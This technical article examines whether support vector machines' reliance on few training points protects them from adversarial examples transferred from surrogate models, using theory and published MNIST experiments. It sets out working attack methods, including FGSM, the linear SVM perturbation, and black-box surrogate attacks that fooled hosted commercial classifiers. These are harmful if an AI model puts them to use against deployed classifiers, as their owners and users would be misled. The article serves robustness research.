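# Dependence on few training points and vulnerability to transferred adversarial attacks

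## Support vectors, dependence on training data, and transferred attacks

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Training produces a decision boundary, a surface with one class on each side. In an SVM, this boundary depends on only some of the training examples, called support vectors. Deleting all the others and retraining would produce the same boundary. In many other methods, nearly every example affects the result.

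A small, deliberately chosen change to an input can flip the class that any common kind of classifier assigns to it, even when a person sees no difference. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attacks of this kind to 1988 and the first on linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that an attacker can build such inputs efficiently by following a model's gradient. One group, led by Battista Biggio, tried the method on SVMs.

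Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others, even those with a different architecture or no training data in common, and that the fooled models often give the same wrong answer. An SVM's reliance on a few training points might make it less vulnerable to these transferred attacks, or more vulnerable, or might have little effect.

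### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that lies close to an ordinary input x but that the model assigns to a different class. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard condition that the perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and must change which class gets the highest score. The budget ε limits the size of the perturbation, and p determines how that size is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

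The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. Take an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a perturbation of size 0.25 in L-infinity, 7 in L2 and 196 in L1. Turning seven black pixels white gives 1 in L-infinity, about 2.6 in L2 and 7 in L1. The first change is smaller in L-infinity but much larger in L2 and L1. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, report that L2 and L-infinity attacks alter all pixels slightly, which looks like a blur, while L1 attacks alter a few pixels heavily, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise.

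For a model with a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the weights w determine the best attack under each type of perturbation limit. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, each feature can change by up to ε independently, so the attacker moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under L2, the best attack moves the input parallel to w and changes the score by ε‖w‖₂. Under L1, the attacker puts the whole perturbation into the feature with the largest absolute weight.

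Goodfellow and colleagues extended the L-infinity recipe to models that are not linear. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, θ stands for the model's parameters and y is the correct label. The symbol ∇ₓ denotes the input gradient: the rate at which the loss changes as each input feature changes. FGSM takes one step of size ε in every feature, up or down according to the sign of that rate. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the step is the most damaging one possible within the budget. For a neural network it is an approximation that treats the loss as a straight slope near x.

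The method works well on inputs with many features. If there are n features and the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with n even though no feature moves by more than ε. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a logistic regression classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, a small neural network had an error rate of 89.4%. Later attacks mostly repeat smaller steps of the same kind and bring the input back within ε of the original after each step.

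These attacks require the model's gradient, and so full knowledge of the model. Researchers call them white-box attacks. The attack on a linear SVM is especially simple. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, subtract ε·w/‖w‖ from the input, which moves it towards the boundary by the shortest route. A model's robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly when an attacker may choose any perturbation within that budget.

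### Surrogates and transfer

An outside attacker seldom has white-box access to the model under attack, called the target. The attacker can instead train a second model, the surrogate, for the same task, attack it with full knowledge, and send the resulting inputs to the target. Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot query the target and must gather fresh training data, ideally from the same source. Papernot and colleagues let the attacker query the target for labels and train the surrogate on them. After 800 such queries, a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of the examples made with a logistic regression surrogate, and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%.

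The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples built on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. Papernot and colleagues distinguish same-technique transfer, between models trained with the same learning method (such as two SVMs trained on different data), from cross-technique transfer, between models trained with different methods (such as from a neural network to an SVM).

Published transfer rates depend on how experimenters count errors. A target that misclassifies some clean images will also misclassify some perturbed ones for reasons unrelated to the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) addresses this by normally testing 500 inputs that every surrogate and target had already classified correctly. Papernot and colleagues crafted their same-technique examples from all 10,000 MNIST test images, so their rates may include some ordinary mistakes.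 Rates also depend on whether an attack stops just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary or uses its whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible. Demontis and colleagues treat it as well established that the second kind of attack transfers better.

Adversarial examples can transfer better in one direction than in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. The hardened network had an error rate of 19.6% on examples from the ordinary network, while the ordinary network had an error rate of 40.9% on examples from the hardened one. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no general rule that more robust models make better surrogates among defended image classifiers. The correlation between a surrogate's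 own robustness and its success as a source of attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. The two may be moderately related in either direction for a particular attack, but robustness alone gives an attacker little help in choosing a surrogate.

A model's robust accuracy limits how often transferred attacks can succeed, because if no perturbation within ε can break an input, a transferred one within ε cannot either. So when a transferred attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the same target with the same ε, the white-box attack must have missed some perturbations that work. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. Yadav and colleagues check for it with a black-box attack, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone.

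### How an SVM comes to depend on few points

One class has the label y = +1 and the other y = −1, and the sign of f(x) = w·x + b decides the predicted class. The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the point moves farther from the boundary on the correct side. If the training points can be separated by a straight boundary, many such boundaries exist, and the SVM uses the one with the widest empty strip around it. When w and b are scaled so that the nearest points have y·f(x) = 1, the distance from those points to the boundary is 1/‖w‖. This distance is the margin, so a wider margin means a smaller ‖w‖.

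Real classes overlap, and then no boundary gets every point right. SVM training therefore charges for each violation with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), and minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where C sets the price of violations against the width of the margin. At the minimum, the penalty's push towards a shorter w exactly balances the pull of the individual points. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, in which αᵢ is C times the steepness of the hinge loss at point i. The hinge has only three places where a point can sit:

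- If yᵢ f(xᵢ) > 1, the point lies beyond the margin, the loss is flat there, and αᵢ = 0.
- If yᵢ f(xᵢ) < 1, the point lies inside the margin or on the wrong side, the loss slopes at a constant rate, and αᵢ = C.
- If yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1, the point lies exactly on the margin, at the kink of the loss, and αᵢ can take any value from 0 to C.

The support vectors are the training points with non-zero αᵢ, and only they contribute to w. They tend to be few, but this is not guaranteed. Every training point that the model misclassifies is a support vector, so an SVM for badly overlapping classes can keep a large part of its data. Zhu and Hastie, in *Kernel Logistic Regression and the Import Vector Machine*, observe only that "a sizeable fraction" of the weights are often zero.

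A kernel turns this straight boundary into a curved one. As Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, explain, a kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of similarity that equals a dot product after some mapping of the inputs into another, usually much larger, space. SVM training uses the inputs only through dot products, so the kernel can take their place and nobody has to compute the mapping. The trained model is then

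f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between inputs grows. The length scale σ sets how far a training point's influence on predictions extends.

Differentiating this expansion for a Gaussian kernel gives the input gradient of the score, Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x)/σ². Each support vector contributes a term that points from x towards it if it belongs to the positive class, and away from it if it belongs to the negative class. Nearer support vectors usually contribute more, unless σ is so large that all of them contribute about equally. A white-box attack on an SVM follows the sum of these terms, and a training point with zero weight adds nothing to that sum.

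### Which points count in other models

Methods other than SVMs also produce a sum over training points. The representer theorem shows that if a method minimises a loss on the training points plus a penalty that grows with the size of the function, its solution can always be written as f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ). *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sketches the proof, which splits a candidate function into a part built from the kernels at the training points and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part changes no prediction on the training data and only adds to the penalty, so the best solution has none of it.

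The theorem's sum includes a term for every training point, but some points may have zero weight. In all three kernel machines that Yadav and colleagues compare, a point's weight is proportional to the slope of the loss at that point, so it is zero where the slope is zero. For a given kernel and penalty, the three machines differ only in their loss.

Kernel ridge regression uses the squared error, (y − f(x))². Its slope is zero only where the prediction equals the label, so the weight cᵢ is proportional to the remaining error yᵢ − f(xᵢ) and is almost never zero. Gaussian processes, which treat the unknown function as random and attach an uncertainty to each prediction, give the same formula for the mean prediction when the label noise is Gaussian. Both are dense kernel models, meaning that nearly every training point has a nonzero weight.

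Kernel logistic regression falls in between. Its loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), has nearly the shape of the hinge but never goes flat, and Zhu and Hastie conclude that all of its weights are non-zero. This is true but slightly misleading, because a small share of the points can still largely determine the model's predictions. The slope of the loss is 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))), which is 27% of its maximum for a point with y·f(x) = 1 and 0.7% for a point at 5. Zhu and Hastie also built a point-sparse model from the logistic loss by adding training points one at a time and stopping once further points hardly improved the fit.

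Two other methods don't use this kind of sum. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training data and gives a new input the label of the closest stored point, or the majority label among the closest few. Each prediction depends only on those nearby points, though nearly every stored point may affect predictions somewhere in the input space. Because selecting only the closest point leaves no useful gradient, Papernot and colleagues attacked a smoothed version in which every stored point contributes with a weight that shrinks with distance. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features (such as "is this pixel brighter than 0.4?") until it reaches a class. The training points determine the tests and their thresholds, but the finished tree doesn't refer to those points. The tree has no gradient to follow either, so the attack of Papernot and colleagues searches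 for a neighbouring branch that ends in another class and changes the features that lead there.

### Four points on a line

A small example has four training points on a line, with negative ones at −3 and −1 and positive ones at 1 and 4. The SVM puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the innermost points, with a margin of 1. Its score is f(x) = x, and the weights αᵢ, from left to right, are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so only the points at −1 and 1 determine the boundary.

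For comparison, least squares, the simplest relative of kernel ridge regression, fits a straight line to the labels and puts the boundary where the line crosses zero. With two points in each class, that crossing is the average of the four positions, 0.25. The line misses the four labels by 0.09, 0.58, 0.75 and 0.26, so all four points contribute to the solution.

| Training points | SVM boundary | Least-squares boundary |
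|---|---|---|
| −3, −1 and 1, 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −3, −1 and 1, 9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| −3, −0.5 and 1, 4 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Moving the far positive point from 4 to 9 does not change the SVM boundary, because the point was already on the flat part of the hinge loss and could be anywhere to the right of 1 without effect. The least-squares boundary moves to 1.5 and now misclassifies the training point at 1. Squared error penalises points for being too far on the correct side as well as for being wrong, and the line tilts to reduce that penalty.

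Moving a near point instead shifts the SVM boundary more than the least-squares boundary. When the negative point at −1 moves to −0.5, the SVM boundary moves by 0.25 and the least-squares boundary by 0.125. In general, the SVM boundary moves by half of any small shift in either innermost point and does not move when either outer point shifts slightly. The least-squares boundary moves by a quarter of the shift in any of the four points. These fractions add up to one across the four points in both models, so the SVM has the same total sensitivity to its training data as least squares, but concentrated on the two points nearest the boundary.

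Shifting training points is an attack called poisoning. An attacker who uses adversarial examples leaves the training data alone and alters a new input. Dependence on training data still matters for transferred attacks because a surrogate usually learns from other data, or by another method, and so has its boundary in a different place.

Suppose the least-squares model is the surrogate, the SVM is the target, and both classify the input 0.5 as positive. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can move the input to 0.2. The surrogate, whose boundary is at 0.25, misclassifies this point, but the SVM still classifies it correctly. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can reach −0.1, which both models misclassify. The gap between the two boundaries therefore protects the target only against perturbations too small to cross it. In this one-dimensional example, only one direction leads toward the boundaries,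 and an attack computed on the surrogate always uses it. With 784 pixels there are countless directions, and one that works against the surrogate may not work against the target.

### Two kinds of sparsity, and three answers

Writers use "sparse" for two different properties of a model. An SVM is point-sparse, meaning its predictions depend on a small share of the training points. A feature-sparse model, such as a decision tree with a few splits, uses few of the input features. Neither property implies the other. A linear SVM with only two support vectors, one image from each class, has a weight vector proportional to the difference between the two images, so it puts weight on every pixel where they differ. A logistic regression with a penalty that drives most pixel weights to zero may use a dozen pixels, but every training image still affects those weights.

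The two kinds of sparsity bear on an attacker differently. The number of features in use directly alters what a given budget can buy, as the formulas for the linear score show. The number of training points in use appears nowhere in those formulas. It can matter only through its effect on where the boundary lies and which way the gradient points. (Demontis and colleagues also speak of sparse attacks, meaning perturbations that change few features, which is a property of the attack and of neither model.)

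There are three answers to whether point-sparsity affects vulnerability to transferred attacks. Few researchers have argued outright that it reduces vulnerability or that it increases it, and both answers are largely reconstructions from remarks about margins and from measured transfer rates.

- Dependence on few points protects a model, because a wide margin keeps the boundary away from most inputs and a surrogate with different support vectors will misjudge where the boundary runs.
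- Dependence on few points exposes a model, because so little data holds the boundary in place that it can lean in directions which the remaining points would have corrected, and attacks from other models can push inputs across it there.
- The number of points matters little, because transfer depends mainly on how large the target's input gradients are and how closely the surrogate's gradients line up with them, which is the account that Demontis and colleagues develop.

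## The case that depending on few points protects a model

An SVM's reliance on few training points would protect it from transferred attacks if three things were true:

1. An SVM's boundary depends on only a small share of its training points.
2. SVMs trained on separate samples have no support vectors in common, and therefore have different boundaries.
3. Attacks built on one SVM therefore often fail on another.

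This argument is a reconstruction. The closest published remark is from Papernot and colleagues, who in 2016 found comparatively low transfer between SVMs and suggested that margin maximisation might explain it.

The argument has some intuitive appeal. If a few hundred nearby images determine the target's decision boundary, and a few hundred different images determine the boundary of a surrogate trained on other data, the two boundaries could easily differ. A method that averages over all its training data might produce more similar boundaries from one sample to the next.

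Each step of this argument has a weakness. An SVM can have many support vectors if the classes are noisy or overlap. Different support vectors can also produce nearly the same boundary. Finally, the 2016 experiment used much smaller perturbations for SVMs than for the models it compared them with.

### How many support vectors an SVM keeps

A training point has zero weight only if the SVM classifies it correctly with room to spare, and a short calculation shows how often that can happen. Write ξᵢ for the hinge loss at training point i. At the solution, the weights satisfy

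Σᵢ αᵢ = ‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ ξᵢ.

No weight exceeds C, so at least Σᵢ αᵢ / C points have non-zero weight. By the equation, Σᵢ αᵢ / C is at least Σᵢ ξᵢ, the total hinge loss on the training data, so the number of support vectors is at least the total hinge loss. For example, an SVM trained on 10,000 images with an average hinge loss of 0.1 has at least 1,000 support vectors.

Labels are noisy when the same input can carry either label, as with a scrawl that some writers meant as a 4 and others as a 9. This noise keeps the average loss above zero however much data there is. The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on such data. *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* (Steinwart, 2003) shows that with kernels flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, such as the Gaussian kernel, the share of training points that become support vectors is eventually at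 least the Bayes risk. With noisy labels, the number of support vectors therefore grows in proportion to the data.

A follow-up by Steinwart, *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines—Some Asymptotically Sharp Bounds*, gives the exact limits for the Gaussian kernel. These limits hold for noisy data when regularisation weakens slowly enough as the sample grows.

| Loss used in training | Share of training points with non-zero weight, in the limit |
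|---|---|
| Hinge (the standard SVM) | Twice the Bayes risk |
| Squared hinge | The probability that an input falls where labels are noisy |
| Squared error | 1 |

The factor of two comes from the shape of the hinge loss. With enough data, the score settles near +1 where the positive label is likelier and near −1 where the negative label is likelier. A point with the less likely label then has y·f(x) close to −1 and a hinge loss close to 2. Such points make up a share of the data equal to the Bayes risk, and all of them are support vectors. About as many points with the likelier label must also be support vectors to balance their effect on the fit. If a random 5% of the labels in an otherwise clean dataset are wrong, about 10% of the data become support vectors, or 1,000 images out of 10,000 and 6,000 out of 60,000.

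The squared hinge, a common variant, is also flat beyond the margin, yet it can turn nearly every training point into a support vector. This happens in the limit if labels are noisy everywhere, even when the noise is so slight that the Bayes risk is close to zero. A margin therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is point-sparse.

The premise holds for clean data and a flexible kernel. Steinwart proves that with a Gaussian kernel, no label noise and the offset b fixed at zero, the share of support vectors tends to zero as the sample grows, though their number can still increase.

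The experiments on transfer between SVMs used linear SVMs, though, and correct labels alone do not ensure that these depend on few points. With enough training data, the share of training points that are support vectors in a linear SVM cannot fall below the lowest average hinge loss that any straight boundary could achieve on the whole population. That loss is above zero whenever no straight boundary separates the classes, even if every label is correct.

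There is also more than one way to count the training points a linear model depends on. The weight vector of a linear SVM on 784-pixel images has 784 entries, so some combination of at most 784 training images can always reproduce it, even if training gave non-zero weight to 3,000. Steinwart makes the same point about any kernel with a finite-dimensional feature space. Rewriting the model this way speeds up its predictions but doesn't change which images the result depended on, since deleting the other support vectors and retraining could still move the boundary.

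The strength of regularisation also changes the number of support vectors. In the earlier example with negative points at −3 and −1 and positive points at 1 and 4, only the inner two points were support vectors, each with a weight of 0.5. Reducing C to 0.1 turns all four points into support vectors. The inner points have weights of 0.1, the outer points have weights of about 0.012, and the boundary moves from 0 to 0.5. A lower C penalises margin violations less, so the margin widens until it reaches the outer points. More points now affect the boundary, but the cap on each one's weight is lower. The number of support vectors is therefore a poor guide to how much the boundary would change with different data.

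### How much the boundary changes with the sample

Two SVMs trained on disjoint samples share no support vectors, but their boundaries may still nearly coincide. Whether they do depends on how the data are distributed near the edge of each class.

Suppose 100 training points from each class lie on a line and the classes do not overlap. As in the earlier four-point example, an SVM that allows no violations puts its boundary halfway between the two closest points from opposite classes, and least squares puts its boundary at the average of all 200 points. The table gives the standard deviation of each boundary's position across random samples, for two distributions of the points.

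| Spread of each class | SVM boundary | Least-squares boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, between 1 and 3 units from the centre | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| In a bell curve, centred 5 units from the centre with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

When the classes have sharp edges, the SVM boundary is about three times more reproducible than the least-squares boundary, even though it depends on 2 points rather than 200. Among 100 evenly spread points, one almost always lands very close to the edge, so the point that sets the boundary is in nearly the same place in every sample. When the classes follow bell curves, they have no edge, and the point nearest the other class is an outlier. Its position varies a lot between samples, and so does the SVM boundary. Dependence on few points can therefore make a boundary either more or less stable from sample to sample.

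These SVMs allow no violations of the margin, which amounts to setting C very high. A lower C limits the effect of outliers, and Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved how strong that limit is. They write the training objective as the average loss plus λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the kernel counterpart of ‖w‖, so that a larger λ means stronger regularisation. Removing any single point from a training set of m points then changes the SVM's score, at every possible input, by at most

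κ² / (2λm),

where κ² is the largest value of k(x, x). For the Gaussian kernel, κ is 1.

The proof compares f, the function trained on all the points, with f′, the function trained without point i. Both minimise almost the same objective, and the penalty λ‖f‖² curves upwards in every direction, so two functions that are far apart cannot both be near the minimum. This gives 2‖f′ − f‖² ≤ |f′(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| / (λm). With such kernels, a function's value at any input is at most κ times its norm, so the right-hand side is at most κ‖f′ − f‖ / (λm). Dividing by 2‖f′ − f‖ gives ‖f′ − f‖ ≤ κ/(2λm), and applying the same limit on values to f′ − f again gives the bound on the score.

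The bound is easier to read in terms of C. The two forms of the objective are equivalent when λ = 1/(2Cm), so the bound becomes Cκ². For an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and C = 0.01, removing one point changes any score by at most 0.01, where the margin lies at scores of +1 and −1.

This result doesn't depend on the number of support vectors. An SVM with 50 support vectors and one with 5,000 get the same guarantee if they have the same kernel, λ and m. Bousquet and Elisseeff also derive a bound for regularised least squares, which gives weight to nearly every point. For labels between 0 and B, the bound is 2κ²B²/(λm), which has a different constant but is also inversely proportional to λm. These upper bounds can't show which method is more stable in practice, but they do show that an SVM needn't become unstable just because it depends on few points.

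A surrogate trained on separate data differs from the target in every training point, so the bound for one point has to be extended. Simply adding up m replacements doesn't help, because the total no longer shrinks as m grows. But random replacements partly cancel, and McDiarmid's inequality, which Bousquet and Elisseeff use to bound error rates, takes this into account. Replacing one point changes the score by at most κ²/(λm), twice the bound for removing one. It follows that, at a fixed input, the probability that the score differs by more than t from its average over all possible training sets is at most

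2 · exp(−2t²λ²m / κ⁴).

With a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 training points and λ = 0.1, the score is within 0.14 of that average in at least 95% of samples. Two SVMs trained on separate samples would then give similar scores at most inputs, whichever points became their support vectors. However, λ = 0.1 corresponds to C = 0.0005, which is very strong regularisation. With λ = 0.001, the limit rises from 0.14 to about 14, which is too loose to show that the scores would be similar. The guarantee is therefore useful only for heavily regularised SVMs or very large samples. It also applies only to SVMs without the offset b, and Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether it could be extended to SVMs with an offset.

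Results for large samples also count against the idea that separate samples give different boundaries. Steinwart's proof about the number of support vectors uses the fact that, if regularisation weakens slowly enough, a trained SVM's score approaches the score that the same method would produce from the entire population. It does so at all inputs at once, with a probability that tends to 1 as the sample grows. Two SVMs that are both close to the same function must be close to each other. The proof also covers cases in which the share of support vectors stays constant, so the number of support vectors has no direct bearing on whether two SVMs agree in the limit.

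For linear SVMs, the remaining differences have been described more precisely. *Distance-weighted Support Vector Machine* (2013) builds on work by Koo and colleagues (2008) on the asymptotic normality of the SVM's weights, meaning that in large samples the weights vary around their population values in a bell curve. The curve's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves the typical deviation. *Distributed Inference for Linear Support Vector Machine* (2018) credits Koo and colleagues with the first Bahadur representation for the linear SVM, which expresses the trained weights as the sum of the population weights, an average with one small term per training point, and a remainder that becomes negligible as the sample grows. So a linear SVM with few support vectors behaves like other statistical averages once the sample is large.

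It is unclear how large the sample has to be. The transfer experiments on MNIST used SVMs trained on 10,000 images with 784 pixels each. For a classifier that separates one digit from the other nine, only about 1,000 of those images show that digit. Small deviations in 784 weights can add up to a substantial angle between two weight vectors. Theory for large samples therefore doesn't rule out noticeable differences between the boundaries in these experiments.

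Even clearly different boundaries may give little protection. In a two-class problem, an attack along one linear SVM's weight vector also moves the input towards another's boundary if the angle between their weight vectors is less than 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, the attack approaches the other boundary at half the best possible rate, so doubling the perturbation makes up for the difference. The angle between input gradients is also central to the view that the number of training points matters little. Whether different training data protect an SVM in practice therefore depends on the size of the perturbation as well as on the boundaries, and that size matters a great deal in the main experiment that seems to support the argument.

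### Transfer between SVMs in 2016

Papernot and colleagues split the 50,000 MNIST training images they used into five disjoint sets of 10,000. On each set they trained a deep neural network, a logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, for 25 models in total. They used the test images to build adversarial examples against each model, and measured how often the other four models of the same kind misclassified them. Disjoint training sets suit the argument because no two of the SVMs could share a support vector.

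Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with transfer rates above 94% between all pairs of models. Rates between neural networks were at least 49%. SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted transfer better. Examples built on one of these models fooled it much more often than they fooled others of the same kind.

Logistic regression and the linear SVM both compute a linear score for each digit and train on the same images. They differ mainly in the loss, which gives weight to every training point in logistic regression but only to some in an SVM. If the attacks had been equivalent, lower transfer between SVMs would have been fairly direct evidence that depending on few points protects a model.

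Papernot and colleagues suggested a different explanation, writing that the SVMs' resistance "could be explained by the explicit constraint during training" that maximises the margin. They mention support vectors only in parentheses, to clarify what the margin is, and do not report how many each of these SVMs had. Maximising the margin does not necessarily mean having few support vectors, since a wide margin often comes with many, as in the example with C = 0.1.

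The paper's other results do not suggest that the number of training points drives transfer either. The neural networks and the logistic regressions both learned from all their images and faced the same attack with the same budget, but the lowest transfer rate between networks was about half that between logistic regressions. The nearest-neighbour classifiers stored every training image and were among the more resistant models. In the paper's tests between different kinds of model, SVMs were highly vulnerable to examples built on logistic regression, so they weren't generally hard to fool with outside examples.

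A more basic problem is that the attacks differed greatly in size. For logistic regression, neural networks and nearest neighbours, Papernot and colleagues used FGSM, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel in this experiment. For SVMs they subtracted ε·w/‖w‖ from the input, where w is the weight vector for the correct digit and ε was 1.5. Since w/‖w‖ has length 1, the whole SVM perturbation has an L2 length of 1.5. An FGSM perturbation of 0.3 in each of 784 pixels has an L2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which is 5.6 times that of the SVM perturbation.

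The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because 8.4 is the maximum length. An attack cannot make a black pixel darker, for instance, and it does not change a pixel that has no effect on the loss. If only half the pixels changed by the full 0.3, the length would be 5.9, still almost four times 1.5.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a similar ratio. To compare different kinds of model, Papernot and colleagues matched the attacks by average L1 norm. The SVM attack needed ε = 5 to match FGSM at 0.25 per pixel. By that measure, matching FGSM at 0.3 would take an ε of about 6, four times the 1.5 they used to compare models of the same kind.

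In the experiment with models of the same kind, they tuned each attack until it fooled the source model on nearly every image. The SVM attack reached that point at 1.5, which is why they used the smaller value. The attacks therefore had similar success against the source model but did not push inputs equally far past its boundary. For an attack to transfer, that extra distance has to cover the gap between the source model's boundary and the target's, as in the four-point example.

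Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured such gaps. For each test image, they moved along an attack direction in small steps and recorded where each model's prediction changed. For two ordinary MNIST networks, the average L2 distance from an image to the source's boundary was 1.64, and the two models' boundaries were on average 0.32 apart. An attack of length 5 goes well past both boundaries for a typical image. An attack of length 1.5 would often reach neither, and one tuned to cross only the source's boundary could easily miss the target's. These figures are for neural networks and do not carry over to linear SVMs, but they show how increasing the attack size within this range can turn a low transfer rate into a high one.

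When Tramèr and colleagues used an SVM as the source in these measurements, the gaps between boundaries in the attack direction were much larger than with other sources. They thought the likely cause was that their SVM handled ten digits with ten separate classifiers, each of which distinguishes one digit from the rest. They used the same formula as the 2016 experiment, which lowers the correct digit's score without considering the other nine. If the change also lowers the score of the closest rival, part of the perturbation is wasted. The waste may be greater on another model, where a different digit may be the closest rival. Large gaps of this kind reflect the attack's choice of direction, so they may not support the argument for protection, and a better attack on the same SVM might transfer further.

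The 2016 result therefore gives little support to the claim that different support vectors prevent transfer. Perturbations a quarter of the size or less should transfer less often, even if the SVMs' boundaries were as similar to one another as those of the logistic regressions. The experiment doesn't refute the claim either, because some difference might have remained if both kinds of linear model had faced the same attack with the same perturbation budget.

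### Directions that work against many linear classifiers

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that linear classifiers share adversarial directions. A direction is adversarial for a classifier at a given input if moving the input far enough along it changes the classifier's answer from correct to wrong.

Their simplest theorem concerns a single training set that a straight boundary can separate. Let w* be the weight vector of the SVM with the widest margin, scaled to length 1. Then moving positive points against w*, and negative points along it, is adversarial for every linear classifier that gets the whole training set right, regardless of training method.

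The proof uses the support vectors themselves. The SVM's weights satisfy w* = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the offset b adds the condition Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Take any other classifier with unit weight vector w, offset b and margin γ on the same points. Then

w · w* = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ γ · Σᵢ αᵢ > 0.

The other classifier classifies every support vector correctly with a margin of at least γ, so no term in the sum is negative and the two weight vectors point in broadly the same direction. For the widest-margin SVM, with margin γ*, the αᵢ sum to 1/γ* on this scale, so the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is at least γ/γ*. A linear classifier with half the maximum margin is therefore at most 60 degrees from the SVM, and one with 90% of the maximum is at most 26 degrees from it.

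One theorem counts against part of the case for protection. An attacker who trains a maximum-margin SVM as a surrogate on the target's training data obtains an attack direction that works against every linear classifier that separates those data, however many support vectors the SVM has. The theorem requires the surrogate and the target to fit the same training set perfectly, which outside attackers can seldom arrange.

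Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n points each. They assume that each classifier gets all but a fraction ρ of its own points right with a score of at least 1 in the correct direction, that training limits the length of the weight vector to B, and that no input is longer than R. With a probability of at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction is then adversarial for both classifiers on at least

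(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points from each training set. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, this comes to about 6,800 − 200·BR. The product BR is the largest score that the assumptions allow. If it is 10, the shared direction works on at least 4,800 of the 10,000 points in each set. If it is 34 or more, the formula guarantees nothing. As with the stability bound, small weights make the result stronger, and the number of support vectors plays no part.

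The theorem for separate samples guarantees that two reasonably accurate linear classifiers share an adversarial direction, but an attacker may still be unable to use it. The proof constructs the direction from points in both training sets, and an outside attacker has only one of them. Charles and colleagues also illustrate two linear classifiers for which the steepest attack direction of each fails on the other. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the perturbation either, so the shared direction might be adversarial only for changes large enough to make a digit unrecognisable. It therefore leaves open how often an ordinary attack with a small budget will transfer.

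To address that more practical question, they trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. For every model and every L-infinity budget from 0.01 to 0.40, in steps of 0.01, they attacked 1,000 test images with 40 small FGSM steps. This produced 50,000 examples from SVMs and 50,000 from neural networks at each budget. They also made 50,000 random perturbations as a control, to separate the effect of the attack from that of disturbing an image at all. Each model then classified all three sets.

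Charles and colleagues plot the average accuracy at each budget and describe the results as an ordering:

| Models tested | Most damaging | Next | Least damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVMs | Examples from SVMs | Examples from neural networks | Random perturbations |
| Neural networks | Examples from neural networks | Examples from SVMs, slightly ahead of random perturbations | Random perturbations |

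SVMs were often vulnerable to examples built on other SVMs, while random changes with the same budget did relatively little harm. The SVMs must therefore have shared weaknesses that came from the task and the method. Of the 50,000 SVM examples, 1,000 were built on the SVM being tested, but these could have changed its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The design avoids the main flaw of the 2016 comparison, because the SVM and neural network examples had the same budget at each step and came from the same type of attack. It is a slightly easier test of transfer, though, because random sets of 10,000 drawn from MNIST's 60,000 training images overlap by about a sixth on average, so some pairs of SVMs may have shared support vectors. This overlap seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between SVM examples and random perturbations, but the experiment did not test this.

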